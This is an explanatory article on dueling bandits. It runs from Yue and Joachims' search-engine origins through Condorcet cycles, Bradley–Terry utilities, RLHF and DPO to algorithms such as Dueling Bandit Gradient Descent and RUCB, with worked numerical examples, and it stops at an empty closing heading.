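# Dueling bandits and the origins of preference optimization without rewards

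## Learning from comparisons alone

In the machine-learning problem called a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won, without receiving a score for either. It has to work out which option is best over many such duels while showing few bad ones. Yue and Joachims (2009) named the problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, while studying search engines. The same kind of feedback now plays a large part in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one.

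People find it easier to compare options than to score them. If every option has a score, the best option is the one with the highest average. But a learner that has only comparisons may find that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so "best" needs another definition. Researchers have proposed several, which sometimes pick different options.

### From slot machines to search engines

The ordinary bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A learner faces K options, and each option a gives a random reward with an unknown average μ(a). In every round the learner plays one option and sees its reward. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall against always playing the best option. If μ* is the highest average and a(t) is the option played in round t, the regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(a(t)) over those rounds. For example, if two options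 have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, a learner that plays the worse one in 100 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100 × 0.2 = 20.

To keep regret low, a learner must balance exploitation (playing the option with the best record so far) against exploration (trying the others). A learner that only exploits may never discover a better option, but too much exploration wastes rounds on options it already has reason to think are poor. A good algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

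All of this requires a numerical reward after each round, and Yue and Joachims saw no reliable way to get one for a search engine. Engineers traditionally paid people to grade documents for relevance, which is expensive and doesn't account for who is searching or why. Clicks are free, but they are hard to interpret as scores because users tend to click on results near the top of the page regardless of relevance.

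Interleaving gets around the difficulty by merging the rankings that two retrieval functions (the formulas that order the results) produce for the same query. The search engine shows the user the merged list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. If the merging is fair, a habit of clicking near the top favors neither ranking much, because the user sees results from both in the same list. The outcome is one bit of information about which ranking this user preferred for this query.

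The method spread beyond the laboratory. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) drew on data from two major commercial search engines and a retrieval system for scientific literature. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues cite it in their survey of the field, *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, for the view that people's preferences are often more reliable than their absolute ratings. A later paper from Amazon, *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, covers as many as 75 large online interleaving experiments in shopping search.

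Yue and Joachims let the learner search a continuous space of retrieval functions. In a companion paper from the same year, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues treated the simpler case of a fixed list of K options. Their standard example is a search engine that a company installs on its internal network. The search engine has K built-in retrieval functions and must learn from employees' clicks which one works best on the company's documents. They also mention the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, where most people would struggle to put a number on a single item but can easily say which of two they like more.

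### The preference matrix

In a duel, option a beats option b with probability p(a,b). The preference matrix contains these probabilities for all pairs. One of the two options must win, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, and an option that duels with itself wins with probability 1/2. The basic model assumes that the probabilities stay fixed over time and that each duel is independent of the ones before it. The learner does not see the matrix and can only estimate an entry by repeating the same duel many times and taking the share of wins.

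The margin of a over b is p(a,b) − 1/2, which is positive when a beats b more often than not. Yue and colleagues place an interval of plus or minus √(log(1/δ)/n) around a's share of wins after n duels, where δ is the accepted risk of error, and declare a winner once the interval no longer contains 1/2. The number of duels needed grows with one over the square of the margin. At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.25 typically takes about 50 duels to detect, and a margin of 0.03 takes about 3,300. If the margin is exactly zero, no finite number of duels will settle which option is better.

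Many algorithms need the entries of the matrix to be consistent with each other, usually through transitivity: if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. The weak form requires only that the probability of a beating c be above 1/2. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the margin of a over c to be at least as large as each of the other two margins. Yue and colleagues assume the strong form and a "stochastic triangle inequality", which caps the margin of a over c at the sum of the other two.

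An example adapted from Sui and colleagues shows how little separates these cases. A beats B with probability 0.53, and B beats C with the same probability. If A beats C with probability 0.54, both conditions of Yue and colleagues hold. If that last probability falls to 0.52, strong transitivity fails, although the order A, B, C is still intact. If it falls to 0.48, C usually beats A, so the three options form a cycle. A learner would need thousands of duels between A and C to tell the last two situations apart.

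### Regret when there are no rewards

The learner observes no rewards in a duel, so regret needs a new definition. Yue and colleagues assume that one option, a*, beats every other, and define the regret in each round as the margin of a* over the first option shown plus its margin over the second. In the search example, this corresponds to the share of users who would have preferred the best retrieval function to the ones they got. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, average the two margins instead of adding them, which only halves the regret. Yue and colleagues also define a weaker version of regret that counts only the margin over the better of the two options.

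The regret from a duel can depend on different pairs of options from the pair being compared. Sui and colleagues give a table of six options in which A is best, beating B with a margin of 0.03 and E with a margin of 0.10. A learner that sets B against E incurs a regret of 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, but the outcome gives direct information only about B and E, where B wins with probability 0.58. An ordinary bandit algorithm observes the reward of the option it plays. Here the learner never observes the regret it incurs, because that depends on the best option, a*, which may not have been in the duel. The learner can avoid regret only by playing a* against itself, which yields no information.

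### How consistent people produce a cycle

The assumption that some option beats all the others is often safe for a single person with settled tastes, but it can fail for a group. For example, three voters might rank three options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters rank A, B and C. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

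If a randomly chosen voter decides each duel, the voters become a dueling bandit in which p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all equal 2/3. No single number per option can explain these probabilities, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The regret used by Yue and colleagues is also undefined, since there is no a* to measure against. A search engine can face the same problem because its clicks come from many users, and Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a population can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does.

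### Duels as a game

Game theory has a standard way of handling such circles. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players choose moves without seeing each other's choice, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A preference matrix defines such a game, in which the first player chooses option a, the second chooses option b, and the first receives the margin p(a,b) − 1/2 from the second.

In the three-voter example, an opponent can exploit a player who always names the same option. If that option is A, the opponent can name C and gain 1/6 per round on average, and B and C have the same weakness. The player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the options that the player draws from anew each round. If the player names A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, the expected payoff is zero whichever option the opponent names, because the player is equally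 likely to tie, gain 1/6 on average or lose 1/6 on average.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, concerns all finite zero-sum games. Let w be the first player's mixed strategy, u the second player's, and V(w,u) the first player's expected payoff. The theorem states that

max over w of (min over u of V(w,u)) = min over u of (max over w of V(w,u)).

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy and the opponent then picks the reply that lowers the first player's payoff most. On the right, the opponent commits first. Moving second is often an advantage when players must choose single options, but the two sides are equal once both players may randomize. Their common value is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. In a game built from a preference matrix, both players face the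 same table with the signs reversed, so neither has an advantage and the value is zero.

### Contexts, policies and language models

Which option wins usually depends on the circumstances. A student and a lawyer who type the same query may prefer different rankings. Dudík and colleagues therefore add a context, which is information the learner receives before choosing, such as the query or a description of the user. Each context has its own hidden preference matrix. The goal is now to learn a policy, a rule that maps each context to an option.

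Two policies can also duel if each chooses an option for the same randomly drawn context and the two options are then compared. The probability that policy π beats policy ρ is the probability that π's option wins, averaged over all contexts. These probabilities form a very large preference matrix with a row for every policy, and everything about games applies to it unchanged. Averaging alone can create cycles, even if a single user with consistent tastes judges every duel. For example, if three equally frequent queries replace the three voters above, three policies can beat one another in a circle.

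A language model that answers prompts fits this description. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an option, and the model is a policy, usually a random one because it draws its response from a probability distribution. A person who compares two responses to the same prompt judges a duel. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10 to the power of 470 possible responses of a hundred tokens, so nobody can estimate the matrix pair by pair, and any method has to generalize from a tiny sample. Developers also commonly gather comparisons in batches and train on them afterwards. This resembles what Dudík and colleagues call explore-then-exploit, where only the quality of the final policy counts, not the regret along the way.

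Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on such comparisons, begins by turning them back into scores. Annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns one number to each response to a prompt, to account for the annotators' choices as well as possible. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes p(a,b) to be the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' numbers. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with a high reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight τ. If the annotators' majority preferences form a cycle on some prompt, the reward model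 cannot represent it, because giving each response a single number always puts the responses in an order or ties them.

### Five options

Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options, none of which is obviously the best. Each entry below is the probability that the row option beats the column option.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
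| **Option 2** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **Option 3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **Option 4** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Option 5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle like the one among the three voters, with each win at 0.75. Option 4 has a narrow edge over options 2 and 3 but loses to option 1 in three duels out of four. Option 5 loses to each of options 2, 3 and 4 in three duels out of four but beats option 1 in 39 out of 40. More data would not settle which option is best. Even a learner that knew all 25 entries exactly would need to be told whether to count victories, weigh them by their margins, guard against the toughest opponent, or assume that a hidden scale of quality underlies the table.

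## The view that a hidden utility ranks the options

The five-option table leaves "best" undecided because no common scale underlies it. Many researchers assume a common scale, on which each option a has a hidden numerical utility u(a) and the gap between two options' utilities determines how often one beats the other. Under this assumption, the best option is the one with the highest utility, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

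The assumption also speeds up learning, because each duel gives information about more than one pair. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 options, and without further assumptions the learner has to estimate each of them separately. With utilities, it has to estimate only 99 numbers, because one option's utility can be set to zero. If utility is a weighted sum of ten known features, the learner needs only ten weights, even if there are infinitely many options. A neural network can replace the weighted sum when the options are as varied as a language model's answers.

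Economists have long inferred the value of goods from what people choose, and *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) connects dueling bandits to that tradition.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most widely used version of the assumption in 1952. Their model sets

p(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

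Two options of equal utility each win half their duels. A utility gap of 1 raises the better option's chance of winning to 0.73, a gap of 2 to 0.88 and a gap of 5 to 0.993. These chances depend only on the gaps, so adding the same number to every utility leaves them unchanged. σ is a link function, which is a function that turns utility gaps into probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model is much stricter than transitivity. If A beats B with probability 0.53 and B beats C with the same probability, the two conditions of Yue and colleagues allow A to beat C with any probability from 0.53 to 0.56. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability has to be 0.56. A learner that assumes the model therefore never needs to duel A against C, but it will be wrong about people whose choices do not fit the model.

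A utility also gives a second way to measure regret. If the learner plays a and b, the regret for that round is u(a*) − (u(a) + u(b))/2, the amount by which the pair's average utility falls short of the best option's. This can differ greatly from regret in margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best option has a margin of 0.493 over an option whose utility is 5 lower and a margin of 0.49995 over one whose utility is 10 lower. The two options are almost equally bad when regret is measured in margins, but the second is twice as bad when it is measured in utility.

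Ailon and colleagues also consider counting only the utility of the option the user picks, which suits a shop, where the sale matters. Users pick the better option more often than not, so the expected regret under this measure is never higher than under the average of the two options' utilities.

### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

Yue and Joachims assumed a hidden utility in the paper that named the dueling bandit. Their options are points in a space of d dimensions, such as the weights that a search engine gives to the features of a document. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps a current point and repeats four steps:

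1. Draw a random direction.
2. Go a distance δ from the current point in that direction to find a challenger.
3. Let the current point and the challenger duel on the next query.
4. If the challenger wins, move the current point a distance γ in the same direction. Otherwise leave it where it is.

If a step would leave the permitted space, the algorithm takes the nearest point inside.

On average, the algorithm moves toward higher utility without observing it, even though a worse challenger often wins a single duel by luck. Suppose that utility rises toward the north, so that challengers to the north win 52% of their duels and challengers to the south win 48%. After 100 duels in each direction, the current point has moved north about 52 times and south about 48 times, a net gain of about four steps north.

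The proof requires the utility to be strictly concave, like a hill with a single peak, so that the climb cannot end on a lesser summit. The link function must be S-shaped around a gap of zero, as the logistic function is, and neither function may change too abruptly. Under these conditions the expected regret after T rounds is at most

2λ · T^(3/4) · √(26RdL).

Here R is the radius of a ball that contains the space, L limits how quickly the win probabilities change between points, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. Yue and Joachims measure this regret in margins. The regret per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

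Even with a concave utility, the current point's chance of winning is a convex function of the challenger only among challengers better than the current point. If a smoothed version of this function is also convex at the current point, the bound simplifies to 2T^(3/4) · √(10RdL). Yue and Joachims observed such convexity in many settings but had no theoretical justification for it.

They tested the algorithm on web search data from Microsoft, with 1,000 training queries and 367 weights to learn. Simulated users chose between rankings with probabilities based on NDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. After ten million comparisons, the learned functions scored between 0.589 and 0.596. A ranking support vector machine, a standard method that learns from preferences between individual documents, scored 0.612. The algorithm came close to that score even though NDCG@10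 has jumps and several local peaks, which violate the conditions of the proof. The simulated users had a utility by construction, so the experiment did not test whether real users have one.

### Turning duels into an ordinary bandit problem

Decades of work on ordinary bandits had produced algorithms for many kinds of option space, and Ailon and colleagues reused them for duels. Their main proofs assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear, so a beats b with probability p(a,b) = (1 + u(a) − u(b))/2.

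Suppose the learner draws the left-hand option of every duel from one fixed distribution with average utility m. A right-hand option b then wins with probability (1 + u(b) − m)/2. If the learner counts a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, b's average reward rises with u(b). An ordinary bandit algorithm that chooses the right-hand option will therefore converge on the option with the highest utility.

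The left option contributes half of the regret, so it has to improve too. Ailon and colleagues' first algorithm, Doubler, runs in stages of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. In each stage, a newly started bandit algorithm chooses the right option, while Doubler draws the left option at random from those that appeared on the right in the previous stage. The left side is then as good, on average, as the right side was one stage earlier. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like log T, Doubler's grows like (log T)². If it grows like √T, Doubler adds only a constant factor. The method also works for infinitely many options. When utility is linear in the features, Doubler's regret grows roughly like √T. This is slower than the T^(3/4) growth for Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, but the result requires a narrower assumption about the utility.

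Their second algorithm, MultiSBM, avoids the extra logarithm for a finite list of K options. It runs K copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each left option. The right option of one round becomes the left option of the next, and the copy for that left option chooses the new right option and records the result. The left option is always the same for a given copy, so each copy solves an ordinary bandit problem.

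For large T the regret grows like H · log T, where H is the sum of 1/(u(a*) − u(a)) over all options except the best. UCB, a standard algorithm that plays the option with the highest plausible average reward, has regret of the same order in an ordinary bandit problem. Running K copies could have multiplied the regret by K, but as the copies improve, the best option appears more often on the right, and so more often on the left one round later. Most of the learning therefore soon takes place in that option's copy.

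Dueling bandits cannot be much easier than ordinary bandits. Ailon and colleagues note that an algorithm for duels can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret, so the lower bounds on regret for ordinary bandits also apply to duels, within a factor of two. With a linear link and enough rounds, a learner that sees only comparisons does almost as well as one that sees rewards.

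In experiments with six options, five sets of utilities and three link functions, MultiSBM had lower regret than earlier algorithms in many cases, although Sparring, a heuristic without a proof, did better than MultiSBM in all of them. In the experiments in *Dueling Bandits* (2022), a variant called MultiSBM-Feedback had about half the regret of MultiSBM.

Ailon and colleagues also used win rates from a working search engine, and a single utility fit these poorly. Option A beat B and B beat C, each by a margin of 0.05. The linear and logistic links both imply that A should beat C by about 0.10, but the estimated margin was again 0.05.

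### When the outcome is nearly certain

A linear link has the same slope everywhere, so a given small change in utility shifts the win probability by the same amount. The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, which researchers call saturation. Its slope at a gap of x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero, about 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10.

Where the curve is flat, a duel gives little information about the gap in utility. If A's utility exceeds B's by 5, A wins 99.3% of their duels, and if it exceeds B's by 6, A wins 99.8%. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 duels if the true gap is zero, but about 600 if it is 5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that a learner can predict such duels almost perfectly while its estimates of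 the utilities are still far off.

Earlier proofs accounted for saturation by multiplying the regret bound by a worst-case constant, κ, equal to one over the smallest slope that any pair of options could have. If the largest gap is 5, κ is about 150. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the example of utilities between −5 and 5, where gaps can reach 10 and κ exceeds 22,000. It reports that when utilities are linear in d features, algorithms by Saha (2021), Bengs and colleagues (2022) and Li and colleagues (2024) all have bounds of order κd√T.

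These bounds looked too pessimistic, because a nearly certain duel always involves at least one poor option. As the learner improves, both of its options approach the best one, so the gap between them shrinks and the slope rises toward 1/4. The constant should therefore matter mainly in the early rounds. Ben Yahmed et al. and Zhang et al. both proved this for the Bradley–Terry model in September 2026.

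Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, fits a utility function to all past duels by maximum likelihood. It also keeps the set of other functions that explain those duels almost as well. For each pair of options it adds up the two estimated utilities and a bonus, which is the largest disagreement within the set about the gap between the two, and it plays the pair with the highest total. An option paired with itself earns no bonus, so the algorithm favors different options while it is uncertain. With linear utilities its regret is at most of order

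d√T + κd³,

up to logarithmic factors. The constant no longer multiplies the part that grows with T, and that part matches a lower bound from Li and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SI-CDB, handles contexts. It first picks the option with the highest estimated utility for the current context, then an opponent that also has a high estimated utility and for which the plausible functions differ widely on the gap between the two options. The proof depends on counting the regret of both options, because an excellent option that duels a poor one still produces a nearly certain outcome, so low regret on the first option alone does not prevent saturation. For linear utilities between −B and B, the bound is of order d√(BT) + d²B²κ², again up to logarithmic factors.

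Both bounds still contain the constant κ, but in a different place. With ten features and a largest gap of 5, κd³ is about 150,000. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, d√T reaches that size only when T is about 225 million. Zhang and colleagues' bound contains κ², which is about 22,600 in this example. Actual regret can be far below such worst-case bounds, and GINOP outperformed competing algorithms in simulations of only 2,000 rounds with 30 options.

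Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that, over long runs, learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the true utility function is among the candidates. SI-CDB is also hard to compute because it has to search over all options and all plausible functions in every round. Its guarantee assumes that it solves each search problem exactly.

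A learner can also limit saturation by comparing only options that are close together, as Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent does. Lu, Jadav and colleagues developed this approach in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (August 2026) for settings where the utility may change from round to round. In each round, their algorithm duels two points on opposite sides of the current one, converts the outcome into a rough estimate of the slope of the loss (utility with the sign reversed), and passes this estimate to a standard gradient method. The link function's slope at a gap of zero must be known and nonzero.

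Lu and colleagues measure regret in losses, at both points, against the best fixed point in hindsight. For convex losses, regret grows like T^(3/4), the rate Yue and Joachims had obtained for a fixed utility with regret measured in margins. The rate improves to about T^(2/3) if the losses are smooth (their slope changes gradually) or strongly convex (they curve upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola), and to about √T if they are both.

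### Reward models and direct preference optimization

RLHF applies the same view to language models, with the reward model as the utility function. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over the annotators' comparisons, where r is the reward. GINOP performs the same maximum-likelihood fit after each duel. The reward model can then assign a reward to responses that no annotator has compared, so the practical case for a utility is strongest here. Lu and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry link as a common choice in direct preference optimization (DPO) as well.

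Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty with weight τ. For any reward r, the best policy π gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ), where π_ref is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c,

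where c is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps, so c cancels:

p(a,b) = σ(τ · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − τ · log(π(b)/π_ref(b))).

Developers can therefore train the policy directly until this formula fits the comparisons as well as possible. The utility of a response is τ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference policy did. For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and training has made response a ten times as likely as before while leaving the probability of b unchanged. The utility gap is then 0.23, and the formula predicts that a beats b in about 56% of duels. Each response to a prompt still has a single utility, so DPO, like a reward model, cannot represent the three voters' cycle.

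## The view that the best option beats every other

A utility ranks every option, even those nobody would choose. To find only the best option, a learner can rely on a weaker assumption, that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others in more than half of their duels. In symbols, a* is the Condorcet winner if p(a*,b) > 1/2 for every other option b. There can be only one, because two would have to beat each other.

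If a utility explains the duels and one option has the highest utility, that option is the Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner can exist without a utility. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four options. Option 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6. Option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 2, each with probability 0.9. No utility can reproduce this cycle, but option 1 is still the Condorcet winner because the cycle involves only the other three options.

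The Condorcet winner can differ from the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat a randomly drawn opponent. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.55, A beats C with probability 0.80, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner because it is favored against both other options, but B is the Borda winner because it beats a random opponent 70% of the time, compared with 67.5% for A.

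Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for A. If the aim is to serve a search engine's users, and they prefer A to B, it doesn't matter how well either does against C. Zoghi and colleagues add that finding the Borda winner requires no new methods, because a learner can run an ordinary bandit algorithm and draw each opponent at random.

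The Condorcet winner is also a single option, so a company can install that retrieval function and stop experimenting. No other function would win a majority against it.

The five-option table has no Condorcet winner, because every option loses to at least one other. How often real preferences lack one is an empirical question, and the algorithms in this section assume that a winner exists.

### Strong and weak regret

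Let Δ(i) be the margin of the Condorcet winner a* over option i. If the learner plays i against j, the strong regret of that round is the average of the two margins, (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2, and the weak regret is the smaller margin. For example, if a* beats i with probability 0.6 and j with probability 0.8, the strong regret is 0.2 and the weak regret is 0.1.

The two measures differ most when the winner takes part in the duel. If a* plays j, the strong regret is 0.15 but the weak regret is zero. Weak regret suits an application in which the user sees both options and keeps the better one. A learner that has correctly guessed the winner can keep it in one position and test challengers in the other without adding weak regret, though those tests still add strong regret.

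The names vary between papers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use "strong regret" for the larger of the two margins. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) mainly uses binary versions, which count a round as 1 if it incurs any regret and 0 otherwise.

### Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE

The first algorithms for a fixed list of options assumed much more than the existence of a Condorcet winner. Yue and colleagues' Interleaved Filter picks a reference option and duels it against all the others. It drops any option that the reference clearly beats, and an option that clearly beats the reference replaces it as the reference. This continues until one option remains or the rounds run out.

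The proof requires a complete ranking of the options, strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Under these conditions, and for large T, the expected regret is at most

C · K · log T / Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the winner's smallest margin over any other option and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. This matches a lower bound that Yue and colleagues proved for problems in which the winner has the same margin over every other option.

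Yue and Joachims relaxed the transitivity condition in 2011 with Beat the Mean. Their algorithm next duels the option that has had the fewest duels, and drops an option once its average record against the remaining options is clearly too poor. The relaxed condition has a parameter γ of at least 1. If option j ranks above option k, then γ times the margin of a* over k must be at least as large as both the margin of a* over j and the margin of j over k. Strong transitivity corresponds to γ = 1. The example from Deb and colleagues requires γ = 1.5, because B beats C by 0.45 and A beats C by only 0.30.

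With high probability, the regret of Beat the Mean is at most

C′ · γ⁷ · K · log T / Δ_min.

The seventh power of γ can make this bound useless. In the first version of their paper, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) measured γ in simulated search data and found 4.85 for 16 retrieval functions, 11.6 for 32 and 47.3 for 64. The seventh power of 4.85 is about 63,000, and that of 47.3 is about 530 billion. The user also has to supply γ in advance. If the value is too low, the algorithm may settle on the Borda winner, and if it is too high, the algorithm learns much more slowly.

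SAVAGE, an algorithm that Urvoy and colleagues published in 2013, does without any ranking. Its Condorcet version duels random pairs and removes an option as soon as any other option has clearly beaten it. This is safe because the Condorcet winner loses to nobody, so a single proven defeat rules an option out. For large T, its expected regret is at most

C″ · Σ j · log(KT²) / Δ(j)² + 1,

where the sum runs over the losing options, numbered from j = 2 for the smallest margin to j = K for the largest. The factor j makes the bound grow with K² instead of K, which is the price of testing all pairs.

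The weaker assumption held more often in Zoghi and colleagues' search data. As the number of retrieval functions grew, a complete ranking became rare because some functions beat one another in a circle, but a Condorcet winner usually remained. However, SAVAGE, like the two earlier algorithms, must be given the number of rounds T before it starts.

### How RUCB chooses its duels

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it can run for any length of time. It extends the UCB algorithm for ordinary bandits to pairs of options. Each round has four steps:

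1. For every pair, compute an optimistic estimate of p(i,j), which is the share of duels that i has won against j plus a bonus: u(i,j) = wins(i,j)/n(i,j) + √(α · ln t / n(i,j)). Here n(i,j) is the number of duels between i and j, t is the current round and α is a setting above 1/2. Pairs that have never met get a very high value, and u(i,i) is always 1/2.
2. Choose a champion that could still beat everyone, meaning an option whose estimate is at least 1/2 against every opponent. If only one option qualifies, it becomes the champion and also the favorite. If several qualify, the favorite becomes champion with probability 1/2, and otherwise the algorithm draws one of the others at random. An option that no longer qualifies loses its status as favorite.
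3. Choose the challenger with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion.
4. Let the two duel and add the result to the table of wins.

If no option qualifies in step 2, the algorithm draws the champion at random from all options. If there is no favorite yet, all qualifying options have an equal chance of being drawn.

The bonus favors the champion in step 2 and its challengers in step 3. An uncertain option can therefore easily become champion, but it will not duel itself until there is strong evidence that it beats all the others.

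Consider three options with p(A,B) = 0.65, p(A,C) = 0.70 and p(B,C) = 0.80. A is the Condorcet winner, but strong transitivity fails because A beats C by a smaller margin than B does. Suppose that after 100 rounds B has won 15 of its 42 duels with A, C has won 10 of its 32 duels with A, and C has won 5 of its 26 duels with B. With α = 0.51, the value used in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments, the optimistic estimates for round 101 are as follows. Each entry is the estimated probability that the row option beats the column option.

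| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| **B** | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| **C** | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

An estimate can exceed 1 because the algorithm adds the bonus without a cap.

In round 101, A and B can both still be champion, but C cannot because even its optimistic estimate against B is below 1/2. There is no favorite yet, so the algorithm tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Suppose it chooses B. The highest entry in column B is A's 0.88, so A is the challenger. A wins, and B's record against A falls to 15 wins in 43 duels.

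In round 102 the coin toss selects A. B's estimate against A has dropped to 0.583 and C's is slightly higher at 0.584, so C is the challenger. C could not be champion, but step 3 depends only on how likely it is to beat A. C happens to win this duel.

C's estimate against A therefore rises to 0.601 in round 103. If the coin flip selects A again, C gets another duel, which A wins, and C's estimate falls to 0.587. A lucky win leads to more duels for an option, and these soon correct its estimate.

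The strong regret is 0.075 in round 101 and 0.1 in each of the next two rounds. The weak regret is zero in all three because A took part in every duel.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds B has won 54 of 155 duels with A, C has won 27 of 90 with A, and C has won 8 of 40 with B. The estimates of B and C against A are 0.499 and 0.498. Both are below 0.50, so A is the only candidate for champion and becomes the favorite. The highest entry in column A is A's own 0.50, so A duels itself, as it has in 715 of the 1,000 rounds. The total strong regret so far is 155 × 0.075 + 90 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.175, or about 27.6.

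### Why regret grows like log T

A does not duel itself forever. The bonus contains ln t, which keeps rising while the number of duels between A and B stands still. In round 1,082 B's estimate against A reaches 1/2 again, and the two have another duel. To keep B out at round t, the algorithm needs a bonus smaller than A's margin over B, which requires roughly

n(A,B) > α · ln t / Δ(B)².

In the example, this is about 157 duels with B after a thousand rounds and 313 after a million, so the number only doubles when there are a thousand times as many rounds. Each of these duels adds a fixed amount of regret, so total regret also grows like log T.

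The algorithm has to keep checking because if it settled on the wrong option with a fixed probability of, say, 1%, its expected regret would grow in proportion to T. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that a learner that knows T and separates exploration from exploitation can avoid this by allowing an error probability of 1/T. A mistake adds at most about T to its regret, so the expected regret from mistakes is at most about a constant. The number of duels needed for an error probability δ grows like log(1/δ), which becomes log T when δ = 1/T. RUCB gets the same effect without knowing T by letting its bonuses grow.

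In the 2013 version of the algorithm, which had no favorite, the bound on regret was a sum over all pairs and therefore grew with K². The 2014 version brings this down to K. Once A has dueled itself at a time when all the estimates are reliable, it remains the favorite. It is then champion at least half the time, so duels between two losers soon give way to a duel with A. For α above 1, the part of the bound on expected regret that grows with T is

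Σ 2α · (Δ(j) + 4Δ_max) / Δ(j)² · ln T,

summed over the losing options, where Δ_max is the winner's largest margin. Zoghi and colleagues call the result surprising, since a preference matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries and the algorithm assumes almost nothing about them.

The bound is loose in small problems. With α just above 1, it is about 134 · ln T in the three-option example, or about 930 after 1,000 rounds. Even a learner that played C against itself in every round would have a regret of only 200.

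The experimental results were more favorable. Zoghi and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for 4.5 million rounds on sets of 16, 32 and 64 retrieval functions. Its average regret was less than half that of SAVAGE on every set, and its worst run was better than SAVAGE's best. At the end of the runs, the regret of Beat the Mean was still growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The lowest possible regret

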